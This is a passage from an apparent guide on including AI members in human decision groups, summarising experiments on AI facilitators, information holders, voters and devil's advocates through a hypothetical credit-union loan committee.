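Nearly all the AIs reacted to the warning by avoiding the emptier road, which kept it empty. People noticed that it stayed fast and took it. With ten AIs, there were enough people to balance the roads. With 15 AIs on one road, the five people could do no better than all take the other, for an average travel time of 70 minutes, and they came within about a minute of that. They did this without knowing how many of their group were AIs. When a quarter of the members were AIs, people's average guess was 63%.

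The all-human and all-AI groups took part at different times from the mixed groups, so comparisons with them are less reliable than comparisons among the mixed groups. The AIs' behaviour varied with the model and its settings. All-AI groups of GPT-5.4 mini averaged about 92 minutes with reasoning off and 70 to 75 minutes with it on, while groups of the newer GPT-6 Luna averaged about 90 minutes at its default settings.

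When a credit union team divides up work, three AI members might all choose to check the same part of a loan file, leaving people to cover the rest. That can work as long as enough people remain and they can see what the AIs have missed.

### Why mixing kinds of member can help

Adding an AI to a group of people, or a person to a group of AIs, can improve the group if people and AIs make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,133 written medical cases by combining 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with the answers of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each source, whether a physician or a model, ranked up to five possible diagnoses by likelihood. A formula then combined the rankings, without any discussion. It gave each diagnosis one point for a first place, half a point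 for a second, a third of a point for a third and so on, with more weight for sources that had been more accurate on other cases.

Suppose two physicians and a model each rank a different diagnosis first (pneumonia, bronchitis and heart failure), and all three rank a blood clot in the lung second. With equal weights, each first choice gets one point and the clot gets half a point from each member, so the clot wins with 1.5 points although nobody ranked it first. Correct diagnoses tend to collect more points than wrong ones because members' wrong answers are spread over thousands of possible diagnoses.

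Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved accuracy more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little. Physicians improved the models' results too. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. Two models were more likely than a model and a physician to rank the same wrong diagnosis first.

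Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They asked people and newer models 3,957 questions, many about checking AI systems' behaviour, and used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. Errors correlated at 0.60 between two models and at 0.41 between a model and the human answer. By the formula for independent votes, two models count as 1.25 independent votes, and a model combined with the human answer counts as 1.42.

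Turning that difference into better decisions is harder. People were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of Shi and colleagues' questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and sources. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination afterwards, they averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gained only 0.4 points over AI alone (69.3% against 68.9%).

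These results are less encouraging than those for diagnosis, partly because two sources that disagree leave no majority. The medical study's ranked lists also gave the formula more information, and its human members were physicians rather than recruits from an online platform. But its models are several generations old, so physicians might add less to current ones. A group cannot easily improve its results by asking an AI to think unlike people. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people's and models' errors were positively correlated, and that prompts meant to change this did not reliably do so.

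People contribute less of their own thinking if they see the AI's ideas first. On questions that the model got wrong, Shi and colleagues' raters were right 36.7% of the time on their own but 20.6% when they saw three of the model's suggestions before choosing. The comparison was not randomised, but it gives Ana, Ben and Carla another reason to write down their views before an AI member speaks.

Mixing people and AI can also widen a group's search for ideas. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players had ten rounds to guess a hidden word and received a score for how close each guess was in meaning. Each round's player saw the best guess from the round before. The average best score was 87.8 in games that mixed people and Gemini 2.5 Flash about equally, 72.8 in games that mixed Gemini with GPT-5.1, and about 65 for either model alone.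 The AI players nearly always searched close to the guess they had received, even when its score was poor, whereas people given a poor guess more often tried something unrelated. All-human groups caught up with the mixed ones by the last two rounds, so AI members mainly made the search faster.

A similar pattern appeared when groups passed stories along a network. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), stories from AI-only groups were the most varied at first but grew more alike, while those from mixed groups became more varied and surpassed them by the end. Over the whole experiment, though, raters found the AI-only stories the most creative.

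### What discussion adds

Discussion could do better than pooling by formula, because members can explain their reasoning to a doubtful colleague. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) had groups answer multiple-choice medical questions, discuss them by text and answer again.

| Group | Whose accuracy | Before | After |
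|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | Majority vote | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| Three AI models | Majority vote | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Two AI models | The better one | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| One student and one AI model | The better one | 76.8% | 82.7% |

The all-AI groups used Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the trio, discussion narrowed the accuracy gap between the models but did not make them more accurate as a group. The weakest model rose from 70.6% to 78.0%, and the best fell from 82.5% to 78.5%. Students became more accurate through discussion, while a comparison group that answered the questions twice without discussion barely improved.

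Sheffer and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence. When one student disagreed with the other two and was completely confident, that student was right in 20 of 28 cases, so the group could use confidence to decide when to listen to a minority. For the models, confidence was measured by how often a model repeated its answer when asked again. A model that disagreed with the other two was no more accurate than they were at any level of confidence, so the AI trio could not use confidence in the same way.

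The researchers turned this into a measure that a group can calculate before it talks. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if the group switched to the other answer at the confidence levels where that answer is more often right. The possible gain was 8.0 percentage points for the student–AI pairs, 2.9 for the student trios and zero for the all-AI groups. The measure separates the four settings well but predicts a single group's gain poorly, accounting for only about 9% of the variation in gains.

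The student–AI pairs used the older GPT-4 Turbo. In the 26 pairs where the AI was initially more accurate than the student, its accuracy still rose from 77.4% to 83.0%, so a less accurate partner can help an AI. But students chose to discuss about a third of the questions, mostly ones they were unsure of. On many other questions they saw the AI's answer without really discussing it, and the students' accuracy rose there too, from 76.7% to 90.8%. The settings also differed in their questions and answer formats, and no trio mixed people with AIs. The study therefore can't show whether a second AI member would add anything to a committee that already has one.

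### One AI each, or one between them

*Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong, 2024) reports an early experiment with AI as a tool. The 435 participants worked in 122 teams of three to five, writing careers articles for students and planning a retailer's digital strategy. Some teams had no AI, some shared one ChatGPT access point running GPT-4, and some had one for each member. Independent raters gave the work of teams without AI an average score of 5.59 out of ten, compared with 5.99 for teams that shared an access point and 5.97 for teams with one per member.

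Teams with several AIs therefore did no better on average than teams with one. The estimated difference in overall quality ranged from 0.30 points worse to 0.17 points better, which is consistent with a small benefit, but not with one as large as the first AI brought. Teams with an AI for each member produced more work that was very good and more that was very bad. Those in which one or two people wrote most of the prompts did better, although stronger teams may have been more likely to organise themselves that way.

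In those teams, people did the coordinating. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied AI agents that each served a different simulated user and had to coordinate with each other. In one task, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small to run all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. The single agent also did better at merging software changes before a deadline, placing group orders and bookings, and fitting urgent patients into a full clinic calendar. In the clinic task, the gap nearly closed for some models when each patient gave all the facts in one call.

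Many of the failures came from agents that never acted or acted too soon. As teams on the computing task grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as only a side dish. The agent placing the order had almost always been sent that request, but in a third to a half of cases it placed the order before the message reached it.

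Better organisation recovered much of the loss. On the computing task, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no user of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then outperformed the single shared agent. For orders and bookings, they reran the Opus 5 teams' failures, but blocked the agent from checking out until it had read its messages. This fixed 73% of the failures, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block. In the clinic, clearer booking rules raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%. The single agent had reached 84% without those rules.

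The credit union could start with one shared assistant. If members bring their own assistants, and these can act on a shared budget or calendar, someone should set the priorities, and each assistant should read the others' messages before committing the group to anything.

### The best number depends on the aim

If the committee wants accuracy, the evidence best supports adding one good AI to a group of people. The results on diagnosis and on student–AI pairs both support this. A second AI that shares the first one's errors should add less. None of these experiments varied the share of AIs in a group discussing a question with a correct answer, so nobody has measured the share at which accuracy starts to fall.

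Groups of 24 agreed slightly more with three AI members than with none, but the same was true with 18. Strong agreement is therefore a poor sign that a group has the right mix. For a committee that wants people to shape the result, the AIs' influence matters more, and by that measure three AIs look much safer than 18. Instructions can also change that influence, since accommodating AIs had less say over ideas than stubborn ones at the same share of the group.

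Shares from a group of 24 don't apply directly to a committee of three, where adding a single AI makes it a quarter of the membership. Ana, Ben and Carla would do best to start with one AI member and compare the committee's decisions on past loans with and without it. A second would be worth adding only if it catches mistakes the first misses.

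## The AI as facilitator, information holder or voter

Once Ana, Ben and Carla decide to add one AI to the loan committee, they have to choose what it will know and what it may do. A facilitator needs access only to the conversation, an information holder needs facts about the applicants, and a voter needs a view of its own. One system could do all three jobs, but each affects a group differently.

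### Facilitator

A facilitator reads the discussion as it happens, and in most experiments it knows nothing about the options except what members write.

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented the "Habermas Machine", a system that drafts and redrafts statements on which a divided group might agree. It raised hopes for AI in a role related to facilitation, and *Bringing Everyone to the Table* cites it as evidence that language models can help groups reach consensus. But the Habermas Machine gives people finished text to consider, while a facilitator also has to decide when to speak in a live conversation, and to whom.

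*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports two studies of live LLM facilitators, with 879 people in groups of three. The groups helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members saw three of the charities, privately split a budget among them, discussed it by text for five minutes and then split it again. The researchers scored how closely the three members' splits agreed, from 0 to 100. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donations.

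In the larger study, 225 groups did one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash in that role. Gemini mainly summarised in one of those two rounds. In the other, it checked for six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing before anyone had given a reason, and stepped in when it detected one.

| Average per discussion | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
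|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement score | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | – | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality of participation (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "Felt heard" rating, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator improved agreement significantly. Agreement had little room to improve, since the median score after an unfacilitated discussion was already 100. All three members also had the same information about the charities, so a facilitator had no hidden facts to draw out.

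Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But participation was no more equal with a facilitator, and people did not rate themselves as better heard. The summarising facilitator wrote more than the three people combined. In the smaller study, which compared three models, participants preferred the two wordier ones to Claude 4.5 Haiku, although people wrote slightly more when Haiku was facilitating. A committee that judges its facilitator by a satisfaction survey could therefore easily choose one that writes too much.

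The facilitators also affected where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. These are sizeable shifts, since an even split would have given each charity about 33%. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators made unusual proposals look more established by repeating the splits members had proposed. Suppose Ana opens a loan fund discussion by suggesting 80% for the bakery, and the facilitator writes that the proposal so far is 80/20. Ben and Carla may then bargain from 80 instead of from their own figures.

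The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they did not test their explanation. The task also had no correct answer, so the facilitated splits may have been no worse than the others. Even so, a facilitator that does not argue for any option can apparently influence a decision. The loan committee could reduce the risk by having its facilitator collect everyone's figures before repeating any of them.

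When one option is best, it is easier to test whether a facilitator improves decisions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* reports an experiment in which 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event, with the facts divided among the members. Some groups had no help, some saw a written reminder to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator. The facilitator was either an extra participant or GPT-4o, and had none of the facts.

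GPT-4o got people to share more information. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help, and its groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts on average. But 23% of its groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help and 30% of those with a human facilitator, and these differences in choosing the best city are small enough to be due to chance.

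Córdova and colleagues had more success in their experiment on choosing a faculty candidate. Their facilitator ran on GPT-5 and did not know the candidates' ratings either. Whenever someone wrote a message, it scored its three possible responses (a summary, a nudge or an alternative) from 0 to 100 for helpfulness and responded only if the best scored above 70. The share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. The gain was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

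The two results may differ because of the members' initial preferences. In the city experiment, every member's own facts favoured the same wrong city, so the extra facts had to overturn a shared preference. In the faculty experiment, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, which gave the group an obvious reason to compare them. The faculty experiment also had smaller groups, a newer model and a facilitator that chose when to write, whereas GPT-4o wrote every 90 seconds in the city experiment.

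Part of the gain may also come from groups agreeing more often. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and facilitation made unanimous votes much more common. Some groups may have had a correct majority anyway and needed help only to persuade the third member. However, groups with a shared facilitator also mentioned more of the six facts about the right candidate that only one member held (2.3, compared with 1.7 without AI). With private facilitators the figure was 1.9, not a significant increase.

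A facilitator therefore looks most useful to Ana, Ben and Carla when they disagree at the start and each knows something the others don't. If all three arrive preferring the garage, encouraging everyone to speak may not be enough. A shared facilitator is probably better than private ones, since participants rated it higher on seven of eight questions and it was no less accurate. Some people with private facilitators disliked not knowing what the others had been told.

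### Information holder

An AI can also help by knowing facts about the options. It receives some or all of the information that the members have, answers their questions and may recommend a choice. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) ran a hidden profile experiment with 215 students in 81 teams and found that the AI's contribution depends on how much it knows.

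Each team acted as an airline committee choosing one of four pilots. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. Everyone knew all the strengths of the other three candidates, but six of the best candidate's seven strengths were each known to only one member. Members spent ten minutes memorising their own facts, then talked face to face for up to half an hour.

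Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5 and had all 40 facts. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only that person's share of the facts. The researchers told the teams that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

| | No AI | Fully informed AI | Partly informed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
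| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Facts held by one member mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | – | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Teams without AI did about as well as if they had picked a candidate at random. The fully informed AI more than doubled their success, while the partly informed one made no difference.

The fully informed AI reduced two biases, one of which is the tendency to discuss what everyone already knows. Teams without AI mentioned 58% of the shared facts but only 39% of the facts that only one member knew. In teams with the fully informed AI, the two percentages were almost equal. Teams with the partly informed AI mentioned more facts of both kinds, but the gap was as wide as in teams without AI.

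The other bias is deciding by comparing initial preferences. At least one member had preferred the best candidate before the discussion in six of the seven teams that succeeded without AI, and in all eight that succeeded with the partly informed AI. With the fully informed AI, success no longer depended on whether anyone had initially preferred the best candidate.

Zercher and colleagues argue that the partly informed AI also introduced another bias, because people discount facts that nobody else can confirm. At least one person on the team had seen each fact that the fully informed AI mentioned, but some of the partly informed AI's facts were new to everyone, so the team could not check them. Teams questioned the partly informed AI more often and spent more time discussing the facts that only it had, but they did not make better decisions as a result.

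A simpler explanation for some of this distrust is that the AI gave bad advice. As the researchers intended, the partly informed AI recommended one of the wrong candidates based on its share of the facts. Teams that rejected this advice were right to do so, but they failed to combine the AI's facts with their own. The experiment cannot show whether they distrusted the AI because its facts were unfamiliar or because its recommendation looked poor. These teams also had two people instead of three, which makes them harder to compare with the others.

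The success of the fully informed AI also calls for caution, because it had every fact and recommended the right candidate, so a team could succeed just by accepting its advice. Nearly a third of the teams still chose someone else. Of the 22 teams that got the AI to list all its facts, 18 chose correctly, compared with one of the six teams that did not. The difference suggests that the AI should provide the list without being asked, although more careful teams may have been more likely to ask for it.

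On the loan committee, Ana, Ben and Carla could each give the AI their notes before the meeting. The AI could then open the discussion with one list of facts about the bakery and the garage, marking who supplied each fact so that the others can ask about it. If the AI has only the credit file, its recommendation could be as misleading as any single member's first impression. In that case it would do better to list what the file contains, with a way to check each item, and wait to make a recommendation until the members have added what they know.

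### Before or after people commit

An AI can give its recommendation before the members discuss the case or after they have agreed on an answer. Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared the two orders in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, with groups of four students who worked on 19 logic puzzles. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to 13 of them (68%). Everyone first answered each puzzle alone. Some groups then discussed it and agreed on an answer before seeing the advice, while others saw the advice before discussing the puzzle.

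| Share of puzzles right | Discussion first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers combined, weighted by confidence | 50.0% | 57.9% |
| After discussion, before advice | 57.9% | – |
| Final answer | 75.0% | 78.9% |

The experiment cannot show whether seeing the advice first produces better answers. The groups that saw it first finished 3.9 percentage points ahead, but they had started with a larger lead. They also had two minutes to discuss the advice, while the other groups had one. The experiment was also tiny, with six groups according to the paper's text, though its statistics imply seven.

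It does suggest a possible drawback of each order. Groups that had already agreed on an answer followed wrong advice less often, but they also stuck to their own wrong answers more often. If the committee's AI is much more accurate than its members, letting them settle on an answer first could waste good advice, but if the AI is often wrong, the delay offers some protection against its errors.

In both versions, people wrote down their own answers before they saw the advice, so Natali and colleagues did not test an AI that gives advice before anyone has formed a view. The earlier evidence on committing first is a reason not to have the AI give advice that early. Ana, Ben and Carla could each write down a view and then read the AI's advice before the discussion, while they can still challenge it together and nobody has had to defend a group decision.

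### Voter

A voting AI sees the same application as the other members, forms its own view and casts a vote that counts. How much its vote matters depends on how often the other votes are split.

Suppose Ben is away, and Ana, Carla and the AI vote on whether a borrower will repay. Ana and Carla are each right 64% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two people are both right in 41% of cases (0.64²) and both wrong in 13%. In the other 46% they split, and the AI's vote decides. The group is therefore right in

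0.41 + 0.46 × 0.70 = 73%

of cases, which is better than any of the three alone. With a third person who is right 64% of the time in place of the AI, the figure would be 70%. Ana's own vote is decisive whenever Carla and the AI disagree, which happens in 44% of cases, so the AI has only slightly more voting power than she does.

This calculation leaves out the discussion, in which an AI can change other people's votes. *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of such discussions, with ten pairs of English teachers in China. Each pair formed a committee with an AI member to rank three pupils' essays. All three members prepared and presented a ranking, discussed the essays for up to 15 minutes and decided by majority vote. A scoring model trained on pupils' essays produced the AI's ranking and picked out sentences to support it. Behind the scenes, a researcher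 chose when the AI spoke and which of its prepared types of reply it used.

Nine of the ten committees chose the ranking that the AI had first proposed. This count can overstate the AI's influence, because in eight of the nine at least one teacher had agreed with the AI from the start. Its ranking already had two of the three votes in those committees and would have won even if nobody had changed their mind. Both teachers disagreed with the AI at first in only two committees. In one, they both adopted its ranking, and in the other, the AI gave up its ranking at their suggestion.

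The individual votes are more informative. In seven committees, one teacher agreed with the AI and the other did not. Five of the dissenting teachers switched to the majority's ranking, and the other two moved closer to it. Dissenters often said the other teacher had persuaded them, but one described doubting herself only after she saw that the AI's ranking matched her colleague's. The study had no committees without an AI, so it cannot show how many dissenters would have changed their rankings if only a colleague had disagreed with them.

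Eight of the 20 teachers supported giving the AI an equal vote and five strongly opposed it, while others wanted to give the AI less weight or get to know it better first. One opponent argued that people who are in awe of data already follow the AI, so a vote would give it more power than the humans. Many teachers complained that the AI could not follow the discussion or respond to their arguments. Current language models can do both much better than this AI, which gave prepared replies. That might make an AI member more useful but also more persuasive.

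Adding a second AI can completely change the balance of power. Suppose Carla is also away, and a second copy of the same AI takes her seat. If the two copies always agree, their two votes out of three decide every outcome. Ana's vote never changes the result, and the group is right exactly as often as the AI alone. A different AI in Carla's seat would leave Ana some influence.

| Who votes with Ana | Cases in which Ana's vote decides | Group is right |
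|---|---|---|
| Carla and one AI | 44% | 73% |
| Two copies of one AI that always agree | 0% | 70% |
| Two AIs whose errors correlate at 0.39 | 26% | 74% |
| Two AIs with independent errors | 42% | 76% |

Each AI in the table is right 70% of the time, and Ana's errors are independent of theirs. The correlation of 0.39 is the average that Kohli measured between models. At that correlation, two AIs and Ana would be about as accurate as one AI and two people, but Ana's vote would decide the outcome little more than half as often. Measuring only the group's accuracy would therefore miss her loss of influence.

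In an experiment on bridge design, each participant worked with two AI members, and all three had an equal vote on how to change the design. The researchers varied whether the AIs outvoted the person and how well the AIs performed. People who were outvoted did not react with strong negative emotions as long as the result was better than their own choice. But their self-confidence did not reliably rise or fall with whether the team's choice was better or worse than theirs. A member's confidence after a vote is therefore a poor guide to whether the AIs' votes are helping.

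Even one AI that was often wrong significantly reduced the team's performance. The same arithmetic shows how this can happen. If one of the two independent AIs in the table were right only 40% of the time, the group's accuracy would fall from 76% to 63%, slightly below Ana's own.

When all three people are present, the AI's vote is the fourth, and the committee needs a rule for ties. If Ana, Ben and Carla are each right 64% of the time, independently, their majority is right in 70.5% of cases. The effect of adding the AI's vote depends on the rule:

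- If a coin toss settles ties, the committee is right in 72.5% of cases.
- If the AI's side wins ties, it is right in 74.6% of cases, but people can overrule the AI only when all three vote against it.
- If Ana's side wins ties, it is right in 71.8% of cases.

On these assumptions, the committee does 2.8 percentage points worse if Ana breaks ties than if the AI does. The real difference could be smaller or larger, because people and AIs share some errors and influence each other in discussion. The committee could measure it by recording the AI's vote for a year without counting it, then checking which decisions the vote would have changed and how those loans turned out. In the meantime, the three people would still make the decisions, so it would be clearer who is responsible for a bad loan.

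## The AI as devil's advocate

Ana, Ben and Carla could also have the AI argue against whatever they are about to decide. A devil's advocate is a participant assigned to argue against a chosen target, such as the majority's view or an adviser's recommendation, regardless of what it would otherwise conclude. An AI with a contrarian disposition, by contrast, tends to disagree without being assigned a target. The term comes from the Catholic Church, where an official called the promoter of the faith argued against making a candidate a saint. According to the writer Ozan Varol (2018), this official became known as the devil's advocate because his opponent was called God's advocate.

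### Devil's advocates in human groups

Organisations appoint a devil's advocate so that someone examines a plan critically before everybody settles on it. In the 1980s, management researchers compared this method with dialectical inquiry and consensus. Under devil's advocacy, some members propose a plan and others criticise it. Under dialectical inquiry, the critics must also build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group debates both. Consensus groups just talk until they agree.

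In *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, Schweiger and Finger (1984) called the early results equivocal and suspected that the laboratory tasks had biased them. By the end of the decade, the case against plain consensus looked stronger. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) cite research in which groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better strategic decisions than consensus groups. In their own data, groups using either technique also produced better recommendations than their members did on average.

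It is less clear that devil's advocacy works better than dialectical inquiry. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry in a planning task with 25 groups, but took longer. In two business-game experiments reported in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), dialectical inquiry did better than both devil's advocacy and consensus.

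Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe more than 20 years of research in which devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both outperformed procedures where an expert gives unchallenged advice. This older comparison is close to the situation of a group with an AI adviser.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an appointed critic works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested this. Each participant considered a case about compensation and read arguments that seemed to come from other group members but were all written by the researchers. Two members agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some versions a third, person B, argued for a high amount. B's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed that B meant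 them, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

When participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly listed thoughts that supported their original view. Those who had faced sincere dissent were more likely to consider the case from other angles. Since the arguments were the same, the difference came from what participants believed about the speaker.

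Participants may have assumed that the devil's advocate privately agreed with them. Nemeth's group checked this in a later experiment, published in 2001, by varying what people knew about the advocate's real opinion. It either matched the assigned position, contradicted it or remained unknown. A sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of these advocates, even the one who held the assigned view, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending.

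Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Participants tended to look for information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement counteracted this tendency better than devil's advocacy did, partly because of its effect on group members' confidence.

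These results are compatible with the planning studies, which mostly compared having an advocate with having no organised criticism. If Carla has real doubts about a loan, the committee should hear them from her instead of appointing Ben to invent some. An advocate is more useful when all three agree and nobody has looked for problems.

### Why an AI might do better, or worse

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people playing devil's advocate feel their place in the group is under threat, and that they may argue weakly because they don't believe what they are saying. An AI has no standing to lose, so it can criticise the most senior person every week without anyone holding the criticism against a colleague.

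Chiang and colleagues also suggest that a language model can offer genuine opposing viewpoints. That is harder to accept. An AI instructed to object is like Nemeth's appointed critics, in that everyone knows it would have objected anyway.

A small calculation shows what the group loses. Suppose 20% of the loans that reach the committee would end in default. Carla dislikes conflict, so she objects to only half of these bad loans and to 10% of the good ones. When she does object, the chance of default is

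(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 56%.

If an AI advocate objects to every loan, its objection leaves the chance at 20%. The committee can learn from the advocate's reasons, but not from the fact that it disagrees. By contrast, the dissenting panel advisers that eased conformity in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment had reached their answers by their own rules, so their disagreement could be informative.

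An advocate that doesn't believe its own argument might still help by breaking the group's unanimity. In Asch's experiments, one ally greatly reduced conformity, and Nemeth notes that a lone challenger frees other people to disagree even when the challenger is wrong. Carla may therefore find it easier to speak after the AI dissents, even if nobody finds the AI persuasive.

### Challenging a biased adviser

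Chiang and colleagues tested four AI devil's advocates in groups that already had an AI adviser. The advocates ran on GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, so the experiment is better evidence of how groups treat an advocate than of how well an AI can argue. The 350 participants worked online in 120 groups, which started with three members but sometimes lost one. Each group predicted whether eight defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw one from the adviser, a model called RiskComp, discussed the case and predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

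The researchers gave RiskComp a blind spot by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from its training data. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. A quarter of each participant group's cases came from the blind spot, so RiskComp's expected accuracy was about 56%. Participants had reason to expect better, because it had been right on 75% of their practice cases, none of which came from the blind spot.

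The four advocates differed in what they objected to and in whether they took part in the discussion. Another 24 groups had no advocate.

| Target of the objection | Speaks only at the start | Replies during the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| RiskComp's prediction | 28 groups | 28 groups |
| The majority's first prediction | 23 groups | 17 groups |

An advocate that spoke only at the start posted three criticisms of fewer than 20 words each. An interactive advocate went through up to three steps whenever a participant wrote something:

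1. It classified the message as analysis of the case, a question to the group or neither. It carried on only if the message was analysis.
2. It checked whether the message agreed with the target. If not, it stayed silent.
3. It read the whole discussion so far and wrote one or two sentences challenging the participant's reasoning.

Suppose the loan committee's AI adviser recommends approving a loan, and an interactive advocate is assigned to challenge that recommendation. Ben asks how long the applicant has had her job, and the advocate stays silent because this is a question. Carla writes that the applicant's debts are too high. This is analysis, but it goes against the recommendation, so the advocate again stays silent. When Ana writes that six years in one job makes the applicant a safe borrower, the advocate asks whether a steady job is enough to cover the debts Carla mentioned.

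Only the interactive advocate that challenged RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate (p = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about half an extra correct decision in eight. The experiment compared four advocates with the same control groups, so a result this close to the significance threshold could easily be chance. Groups whose advocate challenged RiskComp were more accurate than groups whose advocate challenged the majority, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.064), so the experiment doesn't settle which target is better.

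The improvement appeared mainly among defendants like those in RiskComp's training data, and no advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. Chiang and colleagues point out that their advocate had RiskComp's predictions but no information about its training, so it could not identify defendants unlike those RiskComp was trained on. An advocate for the loan committee would be better prepared if it had a record of the AI adviser's past errors and of the kinds of applicant missing from the adviser's training data.

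When the advocate challenged RiskComp only at the start, groups followed RiskComp's correct predictions slightly more often than groups with no advocate (p = 0.062). This difference may be due to chance. If it is real, it resembles Nemeth's finding that weak or artificial objections can leave people more confident in the view being challenged.

The interactive advocate that challenged RiskComp made discussions about 198 words longer, and its groups were the most accurate in the experiment. But members of these groups rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, and found information from their teammates less useful than members of groups with no advocate did (3.82 against 4.41). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable. If so, a committee that drops its advocate after a poor satisfaction survey might lose an advocate that was improving its decisions.

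Participants found the AI advocate irritating, though some praised its questions. The chat showed it as a red skull, which made its role obvious. It sometimes helped, as when it reminded a group that a defendant was 21 and not a juvenile, but it also repeated itself and asked about facts that were not in the case file. One participant suggested ignoring it: "Let the devil dance by its own". The AI took mockery that a human advocate might have suffered, which supports one argument for using an AI in the role, but the mockery also shows how easily a group can dismiss an advocate.

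### Supporting a junior member

Lee and colleagues tested whether an AI advocate could help someone with little power. Their 96 Korean participants formed 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior. The groups chose whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The researchers told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice, so the junior usually disagreed with the other three. The seniors were also supposed to decide whether the junior received a bonus, but everyone was paid the same.

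Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages, enough for each member to speak about twice. One part of the system summed up the majority's view. Another wrote a reply that opened with a point of agreement and then gently questioned the majority's reasoning. A third checked that the reply did not repeat an earlier one.

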